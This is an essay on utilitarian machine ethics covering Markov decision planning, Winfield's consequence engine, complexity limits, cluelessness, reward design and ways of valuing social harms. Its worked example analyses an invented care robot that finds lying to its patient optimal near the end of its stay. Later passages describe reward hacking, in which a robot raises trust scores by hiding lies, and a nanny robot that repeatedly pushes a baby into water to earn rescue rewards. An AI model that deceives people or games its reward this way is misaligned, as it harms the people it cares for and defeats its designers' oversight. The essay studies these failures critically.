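- a reward R(s) for being in each state.

"Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A solution is a *policy*, which assigns an action to every state.

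Cloos distinguishes a state's reward, which is its short-term value, from its utility, which takes in all the states likely to follow. The standard equation connecting them is

U(s) = R(s) + γ max Σ T(s, a, s′) U(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states, the maximum is over the available actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. U here is accumulated reward, which need not be anybody's good. The Utilibot would find its policy by *policy iteration*. It starts with any policy, calculates the utility of each state under it, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats this until nothing changes.

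Planning ahead can make the invented care robot more honest. Suppose it will stay for ten days, and the patient will never again walk at its request if he catches it lying. A state now consists of the number of days left and whether he still trusts the robot. Each day, lying yields 3 units more utility than asking honestly, but has a 0.2 probability of losing all the utility of the remaining days. Lying therefore has the higher expected utility only if those days are worth less than 15 units, since 0.2 × 15 = 3.

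| Policy | Expected total over ten days |
|---|---|
| Lie every day | 26.8 |
| Ask truthfully every day | 30 |
| Ask truthfully for six days, then lie for four | 35.7 |

No policy does better than the last one. The robot stays honest while it has enough to lose and starts lying when the end of its stay is near. If it stays for only one day, it lies at once, as before.

In Cloos's model, the designer in practice resolves conflicts between speed and safety when she chooses the rewards, although Cloos says that the model gives the robot a way to resolve them. During an emergency, for example, the robot would get a large positive reward for reaching a phone or the patient and a large negative one for every other state, so that it wouldn't take a long, cautious route.

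The first Utilibot also falls short of utilitarianism because it considers only one person. In Gips's sum, its owner would have a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. A second version would measure pleasure and pain as Bentham did. A third would add one more person but still wouldn't count everyone affected.

Nobody appears to have built any of the three. Cloos's paper only "sketches a potential implementation". Twelve years later, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, knew of only two earlier efforts to give physical robots moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own.

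### Winfield's consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a computer model of itself, its surroundings and anyone else nearby. Before the robot acts, its "consequence engine" simulates each possible next action in this model and estimates how much danger that action would create for the robot and for the others.

The introductory example is a human walking towards a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means falling into the hole.

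| Robot's next action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right and collide with the human | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot that cared only about its own safety would turn left or stand still, and the human would fall. Winfield and colleagues added a rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human, which here means bumping into her.

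Adding up the two columns would lead to the same choice, because the collision has the lowest total danger, at 8. But the rule doesn't add the columns, so it can give a different answer. If the robot could spare the human a minor collision only by falling into the hole itself, it would fall into the hole under the rule, but let the collision happen under an equally weighted total. An act utilitarian might not count danger to the robot at all, unless the robot can suffer or somebody depends on it.

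The robots in the experiments scored each action with a weighted sum. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the sum combined how close the action took the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot, whether it left a "human" in danger, and how close it took the robot to the "humans". The robot chose the action with the highest score. Winfield's team chose weights that gave human safety priority over everything else.

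In its experiments, the team used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm with a virtual hole 60 cm square. Other e-pucks played the humans. They could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, so the ethical robot could save one by getting in its way and making it swerve. A simulator on a laptop ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine restarted every half second. Each cycle therefore allowed 300 seconds of simulated time, enough to simulate about 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each.

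On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one "human" headed for the hole, the robot rescued it in every run, though Winfield and colleagues don't give the number of runs for either trial. They then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once and ran this trial 33 times. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the exact results:

| "Humans" rescued | Runs |
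|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

According to Winfield, the robot clearly had time to save one "human", but it sometimes "dithers". It set off towards one, detected the other almost immediately, changed course, and reached neither in time. Its successes were partly luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first and the robot went straight there. The team could have programmed a rule for choosing between the two, but they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide what the rule should be.

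Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, blame the dithering on the robot's lack of lasting memory. They say that remembering the first decision and sticking to it would be "just as bad". This seems wrong on a utilitarian count. The robot made 22 rescues in 33 runs, or 0.67 per run, and a robot that picked one "human" and kept going should have averaged close to 1. For an act utilitarian, saving either one would have been right, so the robot needed no reason to prefer one.

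Vanderelst and Winfield later built another consequence engine, for humanoid NAO robots, and based its priorities on Asimov's laws. About once a second, the robot compared up to five places it could go. If the simulation put the human's safety above 0.75 for an option, on a scale from 0 to 1, that option's score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether it was obeying an order. At 0.75 or below, the score depended only on the human's safety.

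In four experiments, the robot avoided a dangerous spot when nobody else was at risk, went there when the "human" ordered it to, approached the danger to block the "human" from reaching it, and put off obeying an order until the "human" was safe. The software imposed the best option only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which prevented needless switching between options with similar scores. Vanderelst and Winfield tested the robot with only one "human", and the margin might not help with two people in equal danger, because neither rescue would score 0.2 higher than the other.

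Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the e-puck experiment as a program on a five-by-five grid so that they could use *model checking*, a method that examines every possible run of a program. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that no "human" fell into the hole if the robot knew about the danger and had a safe path to that "human". They couldn't prove that no "human" ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the "human". The grid never produced a real dilemma, because whenever both "humans" were in danger, the hole blocked the robot's way to one of them.

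### Is a consequence engine ethical?

Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, objects that the programmers set the e-puck robot's preferences in advance, and that it can deal with only one kind of situation. She thinks it may be what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent, like a cash machine. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield instead considers it an explicit ethical agent because it models the consequences of its actions and uses ethical rules to choose between them.

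Sharkey's view is closer to Moor's definition, which requires an explicit agent to handle many kinds of situations. The objection about preset preferences is weaker, since any robot's values must originally come from someone. Winfield himself claims only a limited kind of ethics for the robot. He quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who concluded that it can take account of one kind of moral consideration, consequences, but may not be able to choose the right action overall.

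The engine can also predict only some kinds of consequence. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) observe that simulation works for physical safety but not for risks to a person's free will and autonomy. They also doubt that it could predict threats to privacy in a small group, such as a family and its health workers. A simulator might estimate how likely the care robot's patient is to trip on his walk, but the robot would need another source for the 0.2 probability that he finds out about the lie, and for the 10 units he would lose if he did.

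## Can a robot finish the calculation with limited time and knowledge?

Winfield's e-puck robot compared about 30 actions and looked ten seconds ahead. A robot that plans for longer has to compare sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 100 two-step sequences, 1,000 three-step sequences and 10 billion ten-step sequences. The e-puck's simulator tested about 60 actions a second. Even if simulating a whole sequence took no longer than simulating a single action, the simulator would need more than five years to test every ten-step sequence.

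### How the work grows

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies complexity theory to this problem, classifying problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A problem is *tractable* if the time grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, n, such as n². It is intractable if the time grows like 2ⁿ, because each extra action doubles the work.

Stenseke first makes the robot's job easier by giving it an imaginary "oracle", which instantly reports how good the outcome of any action or plan would be. The robot only has to find the best one. Choosing among n single actions takes n questions to the oracle, and choosing among plans of one or two actions takes at most n², so both problems are tractable. Plans of any length are not, even if the robot may use each action only once:

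| Available actions | Plans of one or two actions, in order | Plans of any length, ignoring order | Plans of any length, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

Order often matters, since a medicine may work differently before a meal and after it.

This result assumes that the robot accepts only the best plan, that the world doesn't change while it searches, and that a plan's value may be unrelated to the values of its separate actions. The result depends mostly on the last assumption. Two medicines that each help a patient can be dangerous together, so the robot can't judge the combination by adding up their benefits. If values did add up, the robot could go through the list of actions once and keep every one with a positive value.

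No real robot has an oracle. Cloos's Utilibot would have predicted outcomes with Bayesian networks, and Stenseke cites proofs that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general. Approximating the probabilities is NP-hard too. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

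The calculation is fast if the variables form a simple chain, in which each one affects only the next, but a fall at home can have many causes. A fast approximation also exists for networks that contain no probabilities close to 0, but a household robot ought to consider some very unlikely events, such as fatal falls. Stenseke warns that a network simplified to save time may get the causes wrong, which would give the robot a bad answer.

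Markov decision processes offer another shortcut. In the invented care robot example, a ten-day stay allows 1,024 sequences of lying and asking honestly, but the robot needs to consider only 20 states, because on each of the ten days it either has the patient's trust or doesn't. But each further yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and 30 such facts could give more than a billion.

The robot must also know which state it is in. If it has to guess from the patient's behaviour whether he trusts it, it faces a *partially observable* Markov decision process. With a fixed number of steps, this problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case.

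For some problems, no fast method can guarantee even an approximately optimal answer. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten manager who has fewer babysitters than children and must decide how to divide their attention, while any unwatched child gets up to new mischief. A fast method can approximate the best division if the limit on babysitters has to hold only on average.

Stenseke "firmly" concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The proofs support this if a perfect machine must find the best action in every possible case, but they describe worst cases and don't establish how well a robot would do in ordinary ones. A robot with four actions can easily check all 64 ordered plans. Accepting approximate answers would help, although someone would have to decide whether a plan worth 50 is acceptable when the best is worth 100. Delays in the calculation matter most in emergencies,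 and Stenseke (2022) gives the examples of cars avoiding a collision and robotic surgeons treating critically ill patients.

Rules can be much quicker to apply. Stenseke reports that Lindner and colleagues compared ways of judging an existing plan. The time needed to check whether the plan's actions were permissible in themselves grew only in proportion to the size of the problem, whereas judging the plan by utilitarian standards was PSPACE-complete.

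### Effects nobody can foresee

More computing power wouldn't tell a robot what its actions will lead to in 200 years. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that this kind of ignorance leaves consequentialists without guidance. According to MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, he reasons that actions that affect who will be born have massive effects that nobody can trace. Many of the most important actions are of this kind, and a very large number of trivial ones help bring them about. On this view, the effects we can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean".

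In *Cluelessness*, Greaves shows how easily this happens. If someone stops to help an old lady across the road, both of them reach every later point on their way home at a different time. They delay other people by a few seconds, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough to change which child is conceived, and everything that child does is then partly a result of the help. The care robot's patient would have similar effects on the future every time he went for a walk.

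Greaves explains that these effects almost certainly don't cancel out completely. Suppose 10,000 distant effects separate the robot's lie from its honest request, and each is equally likely to add or subtract one unit. Many cancel, but their sum is typically about 80 units from 0, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. The lie's foreseeable advantage was 3 units, so the distant effects would reverse it about 49% of the time.

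Unforeseeable effects can still cancel in expectation. The lie might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century when the honest request wouldn't, but the reverse could also happen. If the robot has no evidence favoring either possibility, it should give both the same probability, *p*. With a dictator worth −D, each option's expected value falls by *p* × D, and the lie is still ahead by 3. Greaves concludes that, in cases like this, foreseeable effects alone determine which action has the higher expected value.

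Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that its cover is a single colour. You have no evidence about whether the cover is red, so the probability of red should be 1/2. You also have no evidence about which of *n* colours it is, so the probability of red should be 1/*n*.

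Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Nobody yet knows exactly how to restrict it. But researchers rely on some version of it when they interpret medical trials, and exact mirror stories seem a clear case for using it. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) similarly holds that we cannot defend the principle independently, but that without it we would have to give up practical rationality altogether.

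This answers Lenman only where the stories mirror each other. Greaves describes a harder problem, *complex cluelessness*, in which there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Mosquito nets, for example, save children's lives, but they may also change the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Because these arguments don't mirror each other, we have no reason to give them equal weight.

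A care robot might face the same problem on a smaller scale. Relatives who no longer have to clean might enjoy their visits more and come more often, or they might decide they needn't come at all. If a designer supplies a probability, the robot can still calculate an expected utility, but the result will look more certain than it is. Greaves instead explores using several sets of probabilities at once. If the lie scores 6 against 3 on one set and 2 against 3 on another, the most permissive rule Greaves considers would allow either choice.

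Other philosophers disagree about how much of the problem remains. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is worse than Greaves thinks. *Clues for Consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so an agent can reasonably follow strategies based on them.

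### Pushing the baby back in

Even a robot that could foresee every outcome would need a sensible way to add up the utilities. Planning methods usually attach a utility to each state of the world, and Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, show how this can go wrong. In their example, a robot nanny gets −0.2 when a baby is in the water and 0.5 after rescuing it, so finding a baby in the water and pulling it out gives a total of 0.3. Each time the nanny pushes the baby back in and rescues it again, it gains another 0.3, so a nanny that maximises the total will never stop.

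Yun and colleagues also try scoring the whole sequence of states. An average gives 0.15 for either one rescue or two, so the extra push no longer raises the score, but it doesn't lower it either. Their "blame" score adds up the bad states after the starting point and divides by the number of bad states in the whole sequence. A single rescue then scores 0, while a rescue, a push and another rescue score −0.1, which gives the nanny a reason not to push the baby. But the score is also 0 if the nanny has done nothing and the baby is still in the water, so the rescue itself doesn't improve the score. A second push lowers the score only to −0.13, a smaller drop than the first push causes.

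None of the three scoring functions in the paper has all nine properties that Yun and colleagues propose. No function could, because one property requires a sequence with a single state to score 0 and another requires it to score that state's utility.

Yun and colleagues think a solution will need concepts such as blame, responsibility and intention. An act utilitarian can resolve this paradox more simply, because the 0.5 doesn't measure the baby's welfare. A rescued baby is no better off than one that never got wet. If a dry baby counts as 0, whether or not it was rescued, and every moment in the water counts as −0.2, the nanny will pull the baby out and never push it in.

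The past is harder to ignore if deception is bad in itself. Two patients may be equally healthy and content this evening even though the robot lied to only one of them. A designer can include the past in the state, for example by recording whether the robot has lied. But recording ten yes-or-no facts can multiply the number of states by 1,024, which makes the planning problem harder.

### Good enough answers and ready-made rules

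Most utilitarians would say that the robot doesn't have to finish the calculation, because total utility is their criterion of a right action and the robot may use another method to decide. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, replies to Lenman in a related way by separating the question of what fundamentally matters from the later question of whether we can reliably track it.

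This is a good reply to the complexity results, since a theory can be true even if nobody can compute its verdicts. It is a weaker reply to the problem of ignorance, because somebody still has to predict which method will lead to the best results. It also doesn't help with the robot nanny, since a criterion needs a correct way of scoring outcomes, as a decision procedure does.

The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested how the criterion and the procedure could fit together, and *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* applies his idea to machines. At Hare's *critical* level of moral thinking, people with enough time and information work out impartially which action has the best consequences. At the *intuitive* level, where they make most everyday decisions, they follow moral rules that have evolved because they usually lead to good results. The philosopher Gary Varner compares such rules to the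 instrument landing system that guides a pilot who can't see the runway.

The paper proposes a medical robot called HedonMed, which would *satisfice*, or accept any option that is good enough. If HedonMed's clock shows it can't finish calculating in time, it follows an intuitive rule. For a hospice patient who is unsure about morphine, the rule might be "take the medicine the doctor prescribes". HedonMed keeps calculating in the meantime, and the finished result replaces the rule.

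According to Varner, someone who has properly absorbed the kind of moral rules Hare describes hesitates to break one even when clear critical thinking shows that breaking it would do more good. HedonMed does not hesitate in this way, which is risky if its probabilities are wrong.

Satisficing can save time if good options are common. Suppose the invented care robot accepts any option worth at least 2 units. The honest request is worth 3 and the lie is worth 6, so the robot can stop at whichever it considers first. If acceptable options are rare, though, it may have to check nearly every option to find one.

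A satisficing robot is not strictly an act utilitarian, because it may choose an acceptable action when a better one is available. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* is inconsistent about this, and ends by describing machines that have "only the duty to produce the greatest good". Its standard for "good enough" is also unclear. An adequate action is supposed to make some people happier without making anyone unhappy, but a doctor following the theory would leave Paul in pain if Peter needed the same medicine to survive.

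Kuipers wants most of the thinking done long before the robot has to act. People and societies deliberate about moral problems for months, years or even centuries, and he wants to "compile" the results into rules that let a robot respond quickly to patterns in a situation. In one of his examples, a self-driving car meets a pedestrian too late to stop. He argues that the car should already have been driving slowly, because the street was narrow and somebody could have stepped out unseen. Once the car can't stop, he thinks it is the wrong question to ask whom it should endanger, because there is no right answer by then.

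Such rules work only if the robot recognises when they apply. Kuipers contrasts a picture of a man clubbing a seal with one of three girls laughing at a fourth. Both show harm, but only the first shows physical violence. In 2016 he thought computer vision could not recognise the moral content of such scenes. Stenseke adds that the action a rule prescribes must be appropriate in every situation that triggers it. Kuipers expects some rules to fail and would send difficult cases for slow deliberation, which may eventually change the rules.

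### Is a robot that follows rules still an act utilitarian?

Suppose the care robot's designers give it a compiled rule never to lie to a patient, and it follows the rule for 100 mornings. On 70 of them, a lie would have done 3 units more good than honesty. On the other 30, the robot has misjudged the patient, and a lie would have done 10 units less good. The rule prevents a loss of 300 units and gives up a gain of 210, for a net gain of 90 units.

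If actual consequences determine which actions are right, the robot acted wrongly on 70 mornings, even though its designers may have been right to install the rule. If expected consequences determine it, and nothing distinguishes one morning from another in advance, the robot acted rightly every time, because the expected advantage of lying was 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9. A robot that allowed for its own mistakes would have told the truth without the rule.

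Once there is good evidence that today is one of the 70 mornings, an act utilitarian would want the robot to lie. A rule utilitarian would still want it to be honest, unless a rule with an exception for such mornings would do more good overall. HedonMed could respond to the evidence if it had time to finish its calculation, but a robot with only the compiled rule could not, so in Moor's terms such a robot acts at most according to act utilitarianism.

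## How can harm to a society's values be measured and counted?

To find out whether a rule against lying does more good than lying when it seems useful, a designer has to put a number on the harm lies do. The calculation for the refused walk included only the effects on the patient, with 6 units for the lie and 3 for the honest request. But other patients may stop believing care robots if one robot lies, and some philosophers think it is bad to deceive the patient even if he never finds out. Whether these harms belong in the calculation depends on what has intrinsic value.

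### Which losses get their own entry?

For a hedonist, only happiness has intrinsic value, so the utility of an outcome *o* is the happiness in it, added up over everyone affected:

U(o) = Σ hᵢ(o)

where hᵢ is the happiness of person *i* minus that person's suffering. Honesty, privacy and fairness don't appear in the formula. If a robot films a patient in his bedroom, but nobody ever watches the film or learns that it exists, a hedonist can find no harm in it.

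Pluralists such as Moore think several things are good in themselves. Ross, whose *prima facie* duties the Andersons used, listed four: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure according to what people deserve. A pluralist's formula needs an extra term for each good other than happiness:

U(o) = Σ hᵢ(o) + w₁V₁(o) + w₂V₂(o) + …

Each V measures one of these goods, and each weight w converts it into units of happiness. Suppose V₁ is −1 if the robot has lied and 0 if it hasn't. With a weight of 4, the score for the lie about the doctor's phone call falls from 6 to 2, and the robot tells the truth. With a weight of 2, the score falls only to 4, and the robot lies. Two pluralists who agree that deception is bad in itself can therefore build robots that behave differently, because pluralism doesn't determine the weight.

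Preference utilitarians measure how far people get what they want. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering recommends this view for machines, partly because its author thinks nobody can define pleasure or pain for every kind of agent without relying on preferences. If the patient wants people to tell him the truth, the robot's lie frustrates that wish whether or not he finds out. A preference utilitarian can therefore count the lie as a harm separately from its other effects, without treating honesty as good in itself.

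The essay also answers the common objection that a strictly utilitarian machine would do things nobody wants. It argues that a machine that satisfies preferences won't do something if nobody wants it. This is a good answer when everyone agrees, but the patient may want both the truth and a longer life, and his daughter may care only about the walk. In the essay, stronger preferences outweigh weaker ones, so the robot might still lie.

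Every extra term makes it easier to count the same harm twice. In the original sum, the patient lost 10 units if he found out about the lie. Suppose the designer reached this figure by counting 6.5 units for his hurt feelings and 3.5 for the wrong of deceiving him. She then adopts a pluralist rule and subtracts 3.5 units for every lie. The lie now scores 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, and the robot should tell the truth. But whenever the patient finds out, she has counted the wrong of deceiving him twice. If she reduces the discovery penalty to 6.5, the lie scores 9 − 1 − 0.2 × 6.5 − 3.5 = 3.2, and the robot should lie.

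She can avoid the mistake by asking what would be lost if the patient never found out, and including only that in the honesty term. She needs to take the same care with trust. If patients who trust the robot less also take fewer walks, she can enter either the missed walks or a figure for lost trust that represents them. She should enter both only if she thinks trust is worth having even when it doesn't affect what anyone does or feels.

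### Measures of health and risk

Health economists often measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. To find the quality weight of a health condition, researchers may ask people how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. Someone who answers "eight" gives it a weight of 0.8. If regular walks raised a patient's quality weight from 0.70 to 0.75 for two years, the walks would be worth 0.1 QALYs.

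QALYs measure both how long a person lives and how healthy they are. A lie that a patient never discovers doesn't reduce his QALYs, and one he does discover reduces them only if it affects his health, for instance by making him anxious. Maximising QALYs can also lead to unfair decisions. For example, a treatment might give either of two people ten more years, but one of them has a permanent disability with a weight of 0.8. Treating her adds 8 QALYs and treating the other person adds 10, so a robot that maximised QALYs would deny her the treatment because of her disability.

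*Willingness to pay*, the most money a person would give up for a benefit, covers a wider range of things. Economists ask people directly or infer it from their behaviour, such as how much extra pay they accept for a dangerous job. When the benefit is a lower risk of death, economists use willingness to pay to calculate the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

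The current US value of a statistical life is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for a base year of 2012, according to the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The Federal Aviation Administration explains that it values reductions in risk, not "life as such". A person's willingness to pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death doesn't mean they would accept death for $14.2 million.

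Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) are rough. When the aviation agency's central figure was $13.2 million, it relayed advice to test conclusions with values from $7.9 million to $18.5 million. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* draws on studies from 2009 to 2023 and puts the American value at $8.5 million in 2022 dollars. The transportation department's figure for 2022 was $12.5 million, nearly 50% higher.

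Richer people can also pay more for safety, and the OECD recommends scaling the dollar value of a life in proportion to national income per person. Its figure for the whole world is $2.7 million. A robot that maximised these dollar values would save one American, at $8.5 million, over three people at the world figure, at $8.1 million in total. The OECD intended its numbers for assessing policies, and says a single value may be more appropriate for a group of countries that make policy together, such as the European Union. A designer who used the numbers directly as utilities would abandon Bentham's "everybody to count for one", but could avoid this by using the same value for everyone.

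These figures also leave out most social values. The US Department of Homeland Security (2024) reminds its analysts that they may not have quantified some important values, including "equity, human dignity, fairness, and distributive impacts". An economist could try to price honesty by asking patients how much more they would pay each month for a robot that never lies. Poor patients would again count for less, and a patient's answer might not include the harm that lying to him does to other people.

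### What happens to a harm without a number

In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles in the air. Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution's Cost to Health* (2026) reports that the agency's 2024 limit on fine particles was forecast to prevent 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits by 2032. Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the dollar value of human life* quotes critics who say the agency now values a life at zero. A spokesperson denied this and said dollars and cents "don't define" the worth of clean air.

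Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the EPA thought its dollar figures suggested more certainty than the evidence justified, but would still quantify emissions reductions. It adds that American clean air law requires the agency to set limits without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health.

The agency's defence is reasonable for people, who can read a table of costs and still remember a harm that isn't in it. A robot that maximises a sum can't do this. If its designer leaves out the honesty term because she isn't sure how large it should be, the robot will behave as if honesty were worth nothing. An uncertain estimate is usually better than leaving the term out, provided she checks whether a higher or lower one would change the robot's decision.

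### Surveys of values and trust

Psychologists measure values without using money. Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, including security, benevolence, tradition and self-direction (choosing one's own thoughts and actions). In one of his questionnaires, people read short descriptions of someone, such as a person who likes to make his own decisions, and rate how much that person is like them. Researchers usually compare each answer with the respondent's average to see which values matter more to that respondent than others.

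The designer could learn from such a survey that her patients care more about self-direction than security, which would be a reason to give their autonomy more weight. She couldn't learn how much more, because a ranking doesn't show how much health would make up for a lie. The survey also measures how much people care about a value, not how much it has been harmed, and a patient may care more about honesty after a robot lies to him.

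Large social surveys measure trust by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful. The answers can reveal changes over many years, but these usually have too many possible causes to blame on a particular lie. Economists also use a *trust game*. One player gets $10 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the stranger decides how much to give back. Sending more indicates more trust, though a player may also send money because she is generous or enjoys taking risks.

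Neither measure shows how bad a loss of trust is, and sometimes it isn't bad. If care robots often lie, patients who trust them less have a more accurate view of them. The designer therefore needs to know both whether patients trust the robot and whether they have good reason to.

### Roff on rewards and the good of a society

*Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) explains why training a robot to maximise one of these measures could go wrong. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In Roff's view, this has the same logic as hedonistic act utilitarianism, with reward in place of pleasure. She worries that researchers who describe a program as "maximising value" are adopting a moral theory without noticing.

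Roff pushes the comparison between a utilitarian and a program too far, since a utilitarian maximises everyone's good and a program maximises whatever its designer chose to reward. But she also describes an important difference. A utilitarian has moral feelings, an upbringing and other people around her, so she has at least a rough idea of the wider good she is supposed to promote, while the program has only its reward and the instruction to maximise it. Roff quotes a warning from Dario Amodei and other AI researchers that an objective covering one part of the environment may make a program indifferent to the rest.

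Suppose the designer asks patients every week how much they trust the robot, and uses their answers as its reward. The robot can increase its reward by telling fewer lies or by hiding them better. If hiding them is easier, the trust scores will go up while the patients have less and less reason to trust it. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a program gets its reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Roff thinks utilitarians have known about this problem for centuries. Bentham held that the simple game of push-pin was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure, so a man who gets the most pleasure from push-pin should apparently keep playing. If we object that he is neglecting his children, we are judging him by a goal other than his own pleasure.

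One remedy is to reward a program for several things at once, just as Moore added to the list of goods. Roff replies that the program would then need a principled way to settle conflicts between its objectives, and that averaging them doesn't guarantee the best outcome. She considers letting fairness decide such cases, or designing programs that can reach a point where they have "had enough" reward. She denies that a program could solve the problem by learning its objective from experience, because how the world is doesn't tell us how anyone ought to act.

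### Values with no common scale

Adding up values assumes that they share a common scale. Philosophers call two values *incommensurable* if they don't. Suppose a camera in a patient's bedroom would bring help sooner if he fell, but would take away his privacy. He may think that neither having the camera nor going without it is better. If the two options were equally good, any small improvement to one of them, such as a free month of service with the camera, should settle the matter. But he might still be unable to choose, which would mean that the options weren't equally good.

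A utility function can't represent two options as neither ranked nor equal, because it gives each option a single number. The designer could use a range instead. If the wrong of lying to the patient is worth somewhere between 1 and 5 units, on top of the original penalty for discovery, the lie scores between 1 and 5 and the truth scores 3. The robot then has no single answer. That may be an accurate description of the problem, but the robot still has to act.

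People also refuse to make some comparisons that they could make. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, point out that people find it offensive as well as difficult to say what their children, their friendships or their loyalty to their country are worth in money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, call a value *sacred* if a community treats it as infinitely important and rejects any comparison with ordinary goods. On their account, somebody who puts a price on a friendship shows that he isn't really a friend, so the comparison damages what he is trying to measure.

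In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. The students judged five ordinary transactions, such as buying a house, and nine illegal ones, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, their moral outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary transactions and 4.48 for the illegal ones. Socialists, liberals and conservatives objected strongly to the illegal transactions, but libertarians hardly minded them.

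The second experiment used 228 participants and a story about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, he can pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. In the other, he has a single liver and must choose between Johnny and another boy. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly, and others that he thought for a long time. Their average outrage, again from 1 to 7, was:

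| Robert's choice | Quick decision | Long deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life or $1 million | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life or another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants wanted the hospital administrator to take his time when he weighed one life against another, but resented him for taking time when he weighed a life against money. In the second case, they were angrier if he hesitated, even when he eventually saved the patient, Johnny. Participants who read about the choice between a life and money were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign. Tetlock and colleagues call this *moral cleansing*, an attempt to reaffirm a value after merely thinking about trading it away.

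These results show that people dislike certain comparisons, but people may still be able to make them. Tetlock and colleagues note that people who claim a value is infinitely important may make choices that contradict the claim. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, found that people often accept such a trade once somebody presents it as a routine choice, or as a tragic one between two sacred values. *What's bad is easy* notes that people typically react this way when asked to express something like freedom in an unfamiliar unit such as dollars. A designer who compared honesty directly with health might therefore meet less resistance than one who priced both.

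The psychologist Jonathan Baron and his colleagues study a similar idea, *protected values*, which people say they would never trade for anything else. If a designer took this literally and gave deception a utility of minus infinity, the robot could be unable to choose between a lie and an honest request. The honest request might also mislead the patient by accident, perhaps once in 10,000 times. Any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so both would get the same score.

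The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* observes that sacred values let people skip weighing consequences, just as someone who never drinks needn't ask whether he has had enough. This is convenient for a robot with little time to calculate, but it isn't evidence that the value is infinite. A utilitarian may still learn something from people's refusals to trade such values. According to the blog post *Tetlock and Taboo*, 90% of people surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoption. They may expect these markets to hurt people, which a utilitarian would already count, or they may think the sales wrong in themselves, which would need to be counted separately. Counting their opposition without finding out which reason they have risks counting the same harm twice.

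### Small harms to many people

Some harms are hard to count because each person bears so little of them. Roff gives the example of someone who jumps a queue because she thinks her time is worth more than other people's. If everyone did this, there would be no queues. Roff presents this case as a problem for act utilitarianism, although a woman who considers only her own time and pleasure is an egoist rather than a utilitarian.

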